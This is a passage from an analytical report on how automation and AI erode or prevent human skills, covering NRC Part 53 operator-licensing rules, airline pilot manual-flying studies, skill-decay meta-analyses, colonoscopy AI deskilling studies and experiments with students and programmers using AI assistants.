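| Merchant shipping: STCW | Fix a position from the sun and stars | None for this skill; certificate renewal every five years | At first certification | Treaty, applied through national law | No first certificate |
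| Rail: 49 CFR 236.1047 | Start, stop and drive an automated train by hand | Set in the railroad's safety plan | None set in the paragraph on manual practice | Federal regulation | Possible penalty for the railroad |

Only the nuclear rule combines regular practice with regular tests of the individual. It is also the one that regulators are now loosening.

### Advanced reactors that need no human rescue

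Part 53 of the NRC's regulations is a new licensing route designed for advanced reactors. It took effect on 29 April 2026, according to slides from the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association. It classes a plant as an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility" if the plant needs human action to deal with some accidents, and as a "self-reliant-mitigation facility" if it does not.

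A plant has to meet five criteria to count as self-reliant, set out in eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*. In plainer words:

- it meets the safety limits without "credited" human action, meaning action that the safety analysis counts on;
- a systematic assessment of the risks reaches the same result;
- the design assigns no function required for safety to a person whose action the analysis counts on;
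- the safety features keep working despite credible human errors, and equipment failures don't create a credible need for manual operation;
- the backup layers of protection don't depend on important human actions either.

The fourth criterion is the most demanding. An automatic cooling system would fail this criterion if an operator had to open a valve when the system broke, even if it otherwise worked well. A design could pass by relying on inherent physical characteristics, or on equipment with engineered protection against human mistakes.

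The regulation grants a general licence to anyone employed at a self-reliant plant in a job that may involve handling the controls, so operators there don't apply for individual licences (text reproduced by CustomsMobile). The licence ends when the person leaves that job. The law firm Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes the effect as a reduced need for site-specific operator licensing.

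Several other checks are lighter at self-reliant plants. The NRC approves the examination programme and can send someone to watch, whereas at plants that depend on people it reviews each initial examination in advance and decides on each licence. A self-reliant plant proposes an "appropriate" interval for requalification examinations, instead of having to give operators a complete one at least every 24 months. Its operator rules also do not require a medical examination every two years.

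A plant that depends on people needs a programme to "ensure" that operators work in their role often enough to stay proficient, whereas a self-reliant plant needs one to "allow" them to maintain proficiency.

The competence mandate is narrower here, but generally licensed operators must still be able to understand plant data, evaluate an emergency and start a reactor shutdown. Their training must include handling the controls of the plant or a simulator. Anyone who fails the requalification examination must come off duty until they pass a retake, which is stricter than the older rule's "may". The plant must also have enough operators to monitor its fuelled reactors continuously.

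This is close to Bainbridge's own advice, because a reactor that shuts down and cools itself has become a system that can simply stop. Requiring its operators to practise interventions that the plant doesn't need would cost money and might add opportunities for error.

The exemption also requires the company to ensure that the design continues to meet the five criteria. If the company modifies the plant so that human action becomes necessary again, it can't keep the lighter rules. The Navy dropped celestial navigation on much weaker grounds. Satellite navigation worked very well, but that didn't show that a ship would be safe without it.

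An AI system might struggle to earn an exemption on the NRC's terms. Good average performance would not be enough, because the exemption depends on what happens after a failure and whether anyone then has to step in. A reactor can shut down into a safe state, but if a hospital's scan-reading software fails, switching it off still leaves patients who need a diagnosis.

### Loosening where people still matter

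Part 53 relaxes the NRC's requirements even for plants that depend on operators, not only for those where engineering has replaced them. It sets no fixed number of shifts per quarter. Instead, each plant writes a proficiency programme, which the NRC must approve, describing how operators will stay in practice and regain proficiency after a lapse. The text also omits the annual operating test, leaving the complete examination every 24 months as the fixed minimum.

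There is a reasonable argument for plant-specific programmes, because seven shifts a quarter is a crude measure of skill and advanced reactors will differ so much that a single number may suit few of them. But a fixed number is easy for an inspector to check and hard for a company to bargain down. The strength of a plant-specific programme depends on what the company proposes and how hard the NRC pushes back.

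Staffing rules have also become more flexible. The NRC had considered smaller operating crews for plants licensed under its older rules, but these would have required exemptions, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026). Part 53 lets a company use analysis to justify its own staffing.

Part 53 also allows more delegation in everyday operation. Plants of both classes may change their output automatically in response to outside signals about demand, provided that an operator, an automated control system or a suitably cautious automatic protection system can immediately refuse a demand that would threaten safety.

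In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul that would "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff", according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). The changes would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants. The added flexibility could mean anything from simpler paperwork to fewer tests, so it is too early to say that the proposal weakens the competence mandate. A schedule of planned rules from the Health Physics Society (HPS, 2026) had already listed Part 55, which contains the shift quota and the requalification rules, for amendment.

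The proposal is part of the NRC's response to Executive Order 14300, which directs the agency to speed up the licensing of safe nuclear technologies. It appears to have been still pending in late October, when the NRC completed a separate rule on reactor designs. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) calls that rule the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations finalised under the order.

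The NRC's reasoning is harder to apply to existing reactors than to new ones. Existing reactors were built on the assumption that trained operators would be there, and a change in licensing rules does not change their pumps and valves. To cut their operators' practice or testing substantially, the NRC would need a different justification from the one behind the self-reliant class, such as evidence that operators would keep their skills with less frequent practice or testing. A competence mandate lasts only as long as the regulator believes that the human fallback matters, and a regulator under pressure to move faster can change its mind before the equipment has changed.

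In its proposed rule for very small reactors (microreactors), published in May 2026, the NRC also asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*.

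## How manual skills fade when automation does the work

A regulator deciding how often people must practise needs to know which skills fade and how quickly. Bainbridge argued that manual control deteriorates without use, but she did not measure the decline. Later research suggests that pilots retain basic aircraft control fairly well through long gaps in practice, although those who rarely fly by hand become less precise. The mental skills used in manual flying, such as keeping track of position and spotting a faulty instrument, seem to fade faster.

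### Hand-eye skills and cognitive skills

Pilots use hand-eye skills to scan the instruments and move the controls in response. They use cognitive skills to remember the steps of a procedure, picture where the aircraft is, do mental arithmetic and notice when something is abnormal. Holding a steady descent towards a runway is mostly a hand-eye task, whereas deciding when to start the descent is a cognitive one.

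Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) ran the classic experiment on how pilots lose skill at procedures and at tracking, which means keeping the aircraft on its intended path. They gave pilots either five or ten training trials in instrument flying, then retested them after four months without flying. According to Gawron's *The Doing* (2019), a review of research on skill retention, the pilots lost more of their skill at procedures than at tracking, and emergency procedures were among the worst affected. The pilots with ten trials did better than those with five, both before and after the gap.

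Sitterley and Berge's 1972 experiment on controlling a space vehicle, also in Gawron's review, gives a rough timetable for skill loss. Continuous control got only moderately worse during the first three months without practice, but performance on procedures was much worse after one month and dropped sharply again at four.

People usually relearn a faded skill faster than they first learned it. One review that Gawron cites found that they typically needed fewer than half the original number of trials. This helps a pilot returning from a long absence, who can take a refresher course, but it is less help when the autopilot has just disconnected and the pilot must fly by hand without practicing first.

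In these experiments, people stopped practising altogether. Airline pilots still fly regularly, but automation does much of the work. They could keep their skills up by switching it off now and then, or by closely following what it does.

### The Boeing 747 experiment

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, and all said they had practised flying and navigating without automation extensively in their early training. Only two said they still practised, at least sometimes, with both the autopilot and the flight director off, and none practised navigating without the flight computer.

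The pilots flew at three levels of automation. At the highest, the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle followed a route stored in the flight computer. At the middle level, the pilots flew by hand, following the flight director, while the autothrottle set the power. At the lowest, they worked the controls and thrust levers using only the basic flight instruments. A copilot employed by the researchers carried out instructions but gave no advice.

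The pilots' control skills were mostly intact. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed by more than 10 knots or 300 feet, or when the course needle reached the end of its scale. During the arrival, pilots using only the basic instruments made seven speed errors in 48 assignments, compared with four on full automation. They made five altitude errors, compared with one, and a single course error. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with so few pilots, that is only weak evidence that there was no real difference.

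The pilots sometimes controlled speed worse with more automation. In the climb after an abandoned landing, they made 12 speed errors in 32 assignments at the middle level of automation and 2 at the lowest. Because a similar but weaker pattern appeared during the arrival, the researchers suspected that the cause was the autothrottle, or the pilots' understanding of how it behaves with the autopilot off. These results make the FAA's advice to practise with some systems on and others off look sensible.

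The pilots did much worse at navigating by radio beacon, without the flight computer. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. Their trouble was in keeping track of where they were and what came next:

- Four pilots did not start a descent to an altitude they had read aloud from their own chart.
- Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach.
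- Seven misjudged the missed approach point, where a pilot who cannot see the runway must give up the landing. Four of them passed at least two nautical miles to the east of it, and the other three announced it at least three miles too early or too late.
- Six then flew the wrong heading.

Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of the errors the researchers were counting.

The last part of the experiment tested whether pilots could recognise a failed instrument. Without telling them, the researchers switched off the system that warns of such failures. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 still followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Those 12 included all five pilots who had not compared it with the other altimeters.

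The researchers then made every airspeed reading in the cockpit false, a more complete version of the failure on Air France 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots slowed down until they triggered the stall warning. Half the pilots had at most two warnings, but the other half had 4 to 13. Unlike the Air France copilot, fourteen reacted correctly to the first warning by lowering the nose, though only five added power.

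The main weakness of Casner and colleagues' experiment is that they tested each pilot only once, late in a long career, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. The navigation results are the best evidence of deskilling, because every pilot reported thorough early training and no recent practice. The airspeed result is harder to interpret. Three of the 16 pilots said they had not had much early training in puzzling instrument readings, and even a well-practised pilot might be unable to handle a total loss of reliable airspeed readings. Pilots who said they practised puzzling readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest, possibly because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

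Retesting the same people over several years would be a better design. The FAA once sponsored such a study, with tests 8, 16 and 24 months after certification, but its subjects were inexperienced private pilots.

### Why watching the automation does not replace practice

Airlines expect crews to check the flight computer's work. When it calculates where to begin the descent, for example, the pilots are supposed to make a rough calculation of their own. A pilot who did this conscientiously would use navigation skills on every flight.

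Casner and colleagues interrupted the pilots about every two minutes to ask whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something unrelated. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on full automation, about 12% when they hand-flew with the flight director, and 7% on basic instruments.

Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match). Those whose minds wandered more over the whole session also got more stall warnings (0.76). Mind-wandering did not correlate significantly with errors in controlling the aircraft.

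When navigating by radio beacons, a pilot has to notice that the aircraft has reached a waypoint, look up the next course and reset the equipment. A flight computer does all of this once someone has typed in the route before departure. The pilot can then glance at the map and agree with it without working out the next course. Casner and colleagues suggest that some pilots lose the habit of keeping track of the flight, and that their navigation skills fade as a result.

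Simple distraction could also explain the correlations. The researchers measured wandering thoughts and errors in the same sessions, and an easily distracted pilot would make more mistakes that day even with fresh skills. The sample of 16 pilots is also too small to estimate the correlations precisely. By a standard calculation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8 for navigation errors, and from about 0.4 to 0.9 for stall warnings.

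Neither explanation supports counting time spent monitoring as practice. Casner and colleagues wonder whether pilots can get much better at monitoring, which fits Bainbridge's point about vigilance.

### Studies in which manual control weakened

Two larger studies found that pilots' hand-eye skill does suffer when they rarely use it. Ebbatson tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline for a doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), and published the study with colleagues as a journal article in 2010.

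The task was deliberately hard. The pilots flew an instrument approach in cloud and a crosswind, with one engine out and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. They could not see the runway and had to climb away on the remaining engine. An examiner rated 78% of them as flying to the standard the airline wanted and the other 22% as tolerable but noticeably weaker, although every pilot had just passed an annual proficiency check.

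The pilots had each flown between zero and ten approaches by hand in the past month. Those who had flown more held a steadier airspeed on the approach, with a correlation of 0.44 after allowing for total flying hours, and tended to make smaller control movements. Total hours did not predict any aspect of performance. Pilots with more years in older, less automated aircraft also tended to make smaller control movements, but they did not fly more accurately.

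Ebbatson's thesis probably overstates the contrast between recent practice and long experience. Judging by the reported figures, Ebbatson used a more lenient statistical test for recent practice than for career-long manual hours. Under the stricter test, recent practice would have five significant correlations instead of twelve, compared with six for career-long hours. The airspeed result would still be significant, and it matters most for safety because many accidents that investigators attribute to manual flying involve poor speed control.

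Pilots also partly choose how often to fly by hand. A link between practice and skill may therefore exist because skilled pilots choose to fly by hand more, rather than because practice keeps them skilled.

That objection applies less to *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), which compared 126 randomly selected airline pilots in four groups: short-haul captains, short-haul first officers, long-haul captains and long-haul first officers. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month, no matter how much they like flying by hand. Each pilot flew a manual instrument approach without the flight director.

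A pilot's fleet predicted accuracy better than any other factor, and the long-haul pilots were less accurate. Recent practice predicted accuracy much better than total experience, experience on the aircraft type or time since flight school. Airlines don't assign pilots to fleets at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But two studies with different weaknesses reached the same conclusion, so a lack of recent practice probably does make manual control worse.

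### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted as an error. Casner and colleagues recorded a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while Ebbatson measured every small movement. On the approach, sideways wander averaged 0.055 of a dot on the instrument's scale for the weaker pilots and 0.023 for the stronger ones. The weaker pilots wandered more than twice as much, but Casner's 747 experiment probably would not have recorded an error for either group.

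The studies also made different comparisons. Casner and colleagues examined whether pilots stayed within operational limits and coped better with some tasks than with others. The other two studies tested whether pilots with little recent practice flew worse than pilots with more. A pilot can fly worse than a colleague and still stay within limits. Casner and colleagues also found some rustiness and recommended more practice on basic instruments.

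The tasks also differed in how much thinking they required. A large jet is slow to lose speed and its engines respond with a delay, so its pilot has to anticipate. Ebbatson suggests that pilots who are out of practice give so much attention to one part of a difficult approach that they check the others too rarely. If so, some of the apparent loss of hand-eye skill is a loss of cognitive skill, although the study could not test this. A 1967 study in Gawron's review offers some support. It found more deficiencies among military pilots who flew only to stay proficient than among those with regular flying duties, most of all in tasks that combined rapid information processing with control of the aircraft.

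The distinction between hand-eye and cognitive skills is useful, but real flying mixes them. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots at least sometimes kept in practice by turning off the autopilot and following the flight director. A competence mandate that counts minutes of hand-flying would give them full credit, even though the flight director was still computing where to steer.

### How fast skills fade without any practice

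In 1998, Arthur and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis of skill loss, which pooled the results of many studies. They expressed each loss in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's performance varies. Someone of average skill who loses one standard deviation falls to about the 16th percentile of the original group.

Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, sets out their results by length of disuse:

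| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

Each row pools different studies of different tasks, and half the results come from the first week, so the figures do not trace one skill fading over time. They do not mean that people forget most in the second week and recover by the third month. Wang's *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (2010), which covered only workplace-relevant training, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear straight-line relationship with time.

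Both meta-analyses are consistent with cognitive skills fading more than physical ones. Arthur and colleagues (1998) found an average loss of 1.15 on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. In Wang's data, as Tatel reports them, performance fell by 0.35 on mainly cognitive tasks and rose by 0.23 on mainly physical ones. But some of the cognitive tasks in the 1998 analysis were as artificial as memorising nonsense syllables, and these provide little evidence about navigation.

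Tatel left such tasks out and included only skills that involve physical movement. With that restriction, the average loss of accuracy within a week was only 0.13 among studies from the same period as Arthur's. Across all years, accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations for each month without regular use, and speed by about 0.06. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), draws on 457 reports and estimates that people lose half of what they gained in training after about six and a half months for accuracy and 13 months for speed.

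These averages are a poor basis for setting a practice interval in any particular job. In Tatel's analysis, time without practice explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy losses. People lost accuracy more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, so a loss of 0.08 a month is probably too high for most real work. The linear trend also cannot hold for long, because it predicts a loss of 2.12 standard deviations after two years. That is more than the 1.49 gained in training, so people would end up less accurate than before they were trained.

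The studies also mostly measure how people lose a skill they recently learned and then rarely used. An airline captain has thousands of hours of experience and sits in a cockpit every week while the automation flies. A general forgetting curve does not show how many approaches that captain needs to fly by hand, so it cannot provide the evidence the FAA wants for any quota.

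## Whether working with AI erodes skill

Experiments with students and programmers show that people can learn less when an AI does the work for them. There is much less evidence that AI erodes the skills of experienced professionals. That evidence comes mainly from one study of Polish doctors, but studies in Japan and Norway found no such loss.

All three studies are about colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of how well a doctor searches is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

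### The fall in detection at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. After that, the software turned on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in about the three months after.

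Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. In a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, Omer Ahmad of University College London called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

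Other measures gave weaker evidence of a decline. The doctors found 0.54 adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.43 after, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.071). The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on AI and human judgment, considers these results hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss. That is fair for the advanced adenomas, though they are rare enough that a moderate decline could go unnoticed. But adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, as the detection rate did, so that result is consistent with skill loss, though less certain.

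### What else changed in Poland

In a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed at the same time can look like an effect of AI. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the extra work might have left doctors rushed or tired. However, the new patients partly replaced screening patients, so the total workload may have grown much less than these figures indicate. A change in the patients seems the more serious problem, because people who had been waiting may have had fewer adenomas. This is hard to check because the records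 gave no reason for the colonoscopy in 37% of cases.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, points out that the study also lacks withdrawal times, which are how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope. Doctors who hurry could find fewer adenomas without having lost any skill.

On AI days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI. However, Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 points. So either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers lean towards lost skill, and suggest that earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefit because the doctors in them had also grown used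 to AI.

The fall was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. At the centre with the highest initial rate, it fell by 12 percentage points. Some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why the rate fell furthest at the best centres, but not why it fell at all four.

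If the fall was real, lack of practice is an unlikely cause. The doctors' practice share, the fraction of colonoscopies they did without AI, was still 47% in the later period. Pilots retain basic aircraft control fairly well through months without practice, so it would be surprising if three months of half-time practice eroded a skill built over decades.

A change of habit is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off, and they cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved less when they had AI help. A doctor who is partly waiting for the software to mark something will miss adenomas. But that doctor may only need a reminder, whereas one who has lost the skill needs retraining. An examiner might also miss the problem, because people search carefully when they are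 tested.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, proposed a more benign reading. They argue that doctors with AI may pay less attention to spotting growths and more to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need without AI. The Polish data cannot settle this, since nobody measured the other parts of the job. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their own work as hypothesis-generating.

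### No decline in Japan or Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023 that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and tracked how the doctors' detection rates changed over time. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved even in the rooms without AI. Those who started lower showed no significant change in those rooms.

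Over three years, the doctors could have improved for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. The study has no group that never used AI, because the doctors worked both in rooms with AI and in rooms without it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) used a different design. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Seven of the doctors were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other six had done more. Mori was also the senior author of the Polish study.

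The inexperienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of patients before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. The rise from 31.9% to 36.3% disappears once the analysis adjusts for which doctor did each procedure. Three doctors with below-average rates did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the final phase, so they pulled the average down less than before. The experienced doctors' rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, with no significant differences.

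Pedersen and colleagues designed their trial to detect a change of five points. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything from a fall of roughly five points to a rise of about two. A loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely, but a smaller loss is possible. The estimate for the inexperienced doctors is less precise.

| Study | Doctors | What the researchers compared | What they counted | Result without AI |
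|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced, Poland | Three months before AI and three months after, with AI still in use on other days | Any adenoma | 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues | One centre in Japan, no novices | Trend over three years, with AI in half the rooms | Any adenoma | No decline |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced and 7 inexperienced, Norway | Before AI and after its removal | Polyps of 5 mm or more | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%. Inexperienced: 31.9% to 36.3% |

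The studies may not contradict each other. AI helps most with small growths, and a doctor who had become careless about those could do worse on the Polish measure without doing worse on the Norwegian one. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might fade once the AI is gone, which would fit a change of habit. There may also have been no deskilling in Poland.

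The Polish situation is more relevant to a competence mandate, because a doctor whose software fails during a working day has to do without it immediately and doesn't get the months that the Norwegian doctors had to readjust.

### The 2026 letters about which growths matter

In February 2026 *Endoscopy* published an exchange about the Japanese results. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, accepted that doctors had kept up their detection rate. But they noted that the group examined without AI had more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. They suggested that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

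Okumura's group answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference. They thought it more likely that the two groups of patients had differed in ways the matching had not accounted for. They also suggested that doctors might have learned from the AI and used the skill in the other rooms.

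The reply gives a rate of 4.6% for high-grade adenomas without AI, but its own figures of 79 cases among 2,356 patients work out to 3.4%, hardly more than the 3.0% with AI. This discrepancy doesn't affect the gap in cancers (31 cases against 16). Okumura's explanation still seems better, because it is hard to believe that a box around a tiny polyp makes an experienced doctor overlook a two-centimetre tumour.

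As Henry and East point out, though, a doctor can raise the adenoma detection rate by finding more tiny adenomas, and it isn't clear how many cancers that prevents. A mandate that tested doctors on this rate alone might preserve the wrong part of the skill.

Nobody has yet shown that AI deskills experienced doctors. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats the idea as a "signal" that needs better studies. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) describes a study that would help, in which researchers would give a tool to different teams at different times, in random order, and test everyone with it switched off. Results from teams still waiting for the tool would show any changes unrelated to AI.

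### Never-skilling among students and programmers

There is little evidence on whether doctors in training are more vulnerable, and it is mixed. The inexperienced Norwegians neither gained nor lost much. Okumura's group cites a retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues in which trainees who had AI during their initial training later did better on quality measures. Clearer evidence that AI can keep people from learning a skill in the first place comes from outside medicine.

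In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students who used a version like ordinary ChatGPT got 48% better grades in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse grades once the researchers took it away. A tutor version, instructed to guide students with hints instead of giving answers, improved practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later harm. But students who used it did not improve comparably when they worked alone.

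Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a smaller experiment with 52 working programmers. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. They asked the programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

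The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 0.74 standard deviations. They did not finish significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was largest in debugging, the skill that someone supervising an AI programmer would need most. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them. Bainbridge made much the same argument about plant operators.

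Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Never-skilling can therefore affect experienced people when their job requires them to learn something new.

How people used the assistant seems to matter a great deal. The four programmers who had it write the code averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. But these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. The overall difference between the two halves of the experiment is much more trustworthy because Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned people to each half.

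Keeping people from using AI is also hard. In an early pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

### The newer trials

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and some people had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

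This comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment they screened everyone on problems without AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% against 89%, and the AI group again skipped more.

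The harm was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers, though, as with the programmers, people chose how to use it. In the second experiment, those who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI.

Fifteen minutes with a chatbot cannot make an adult forget how to add fractions. The AI group had warmed up less and may have had less patience for working alone, especially since nobody paid them for correct answers. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they could not tell whether the effect lasts even a day. The experiments provide little evidence about long-term skill, but they are relevant to situations where people suddenly have to work without automation.

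Other trials found no harm. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that people who had used AI did no worse when they answered follow-up questions without it, and less-educated participants did slightly better. But the questions were about the task they had just finished, so some may have been remembering what the AI told them. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) tested people in new rounds of a game and found no reliable gain or loss. Those who often explained their reasoning to the AI did better than people who had played without it.

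In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), everyone got better at logic puzzles with practice. People without AI gained 1.95 correct answers a minute and people with cheap access to AI gained 1.32, but the evidence for that difference is weak.

The evidence therefore shows clearly that AI can stop people learning from their work, but not that it usually does. The harm probably depends on whether the AI replaces the learner's effort or supports it. Bastani's comparison of two tools is the best evidence for this, because most of the other studies let people choose how to use the AI.

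The trials show more consistently that performance with AI is a poor guide to performance without it. In the game experiment, people who did better with AI tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31), and they also rated their unaided play more highly than people who had never had help. If an employee never learns a skill, both the employee and an employer who looks only at assisted work could easily fail to notice.

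### Long exposure

Most of these experiments lasted less than two hours, while people may work with AI for decades. The few longer studies of learners mostly suggest harm. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework had a lasting drop in performance. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a several-week study by Rani and colleagues. People did better with AI in each session, but their accuracy before getting help did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new questions just after using AI declined. The study had no group without AI, so the cause could be boredom.

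*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers the longest period, nearly three years of student work on a commercial mathematics platform after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that students could easily hand to a chatbot with problems they could not, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concludes that AI reduced the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. The study did not randomly assign AI use, but it shows ordinary use over a long period, which the experiments do not.

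The longest study of experts covered here spans three years in Japan, and half of those doctors' rooms still had no AI. None of the studies follows professionals who hand nearly all of a task to AI for years. The closest evidence is still the research on airline pilots.

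## How much practice keeps a skill, and whether it must involve real decisions

Nobody has yet measured what share of their work professionals must do without AI to stay good at it. Some proposals would make practice mandatory anyway, and one mathematical model seems to give a figure for that share. The kind of practice probably matters as much as the amount, because each kind exercises only part of a skill.

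| Kind of practice | What it exercises | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Rare and dangerous events | Faults nobody thought to include |
| Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer | Forming an opinion on real cases | Working with no AI to catch mistakes |
| Real cases without AI | The whole task in normal conditions | Emergencies, and often the hardest cases |
| Unannounced withdrawal of the AI | Switching to manual work without preparation | Repetition, since it cannot happen often |

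### Simulation

An experiment in a Dutch flight simulator shows how much the design of training matters. Twenty airline pilots spent about half an hour practising engine and rudder failures in a light twin-engined aircraft that most of them did not know well. Ten repeated the same failures in blocks and knew each time what would go wrong. The other ten faced the failures in mixed order, with changing winds and timings, and often knew only that something would malfunction.

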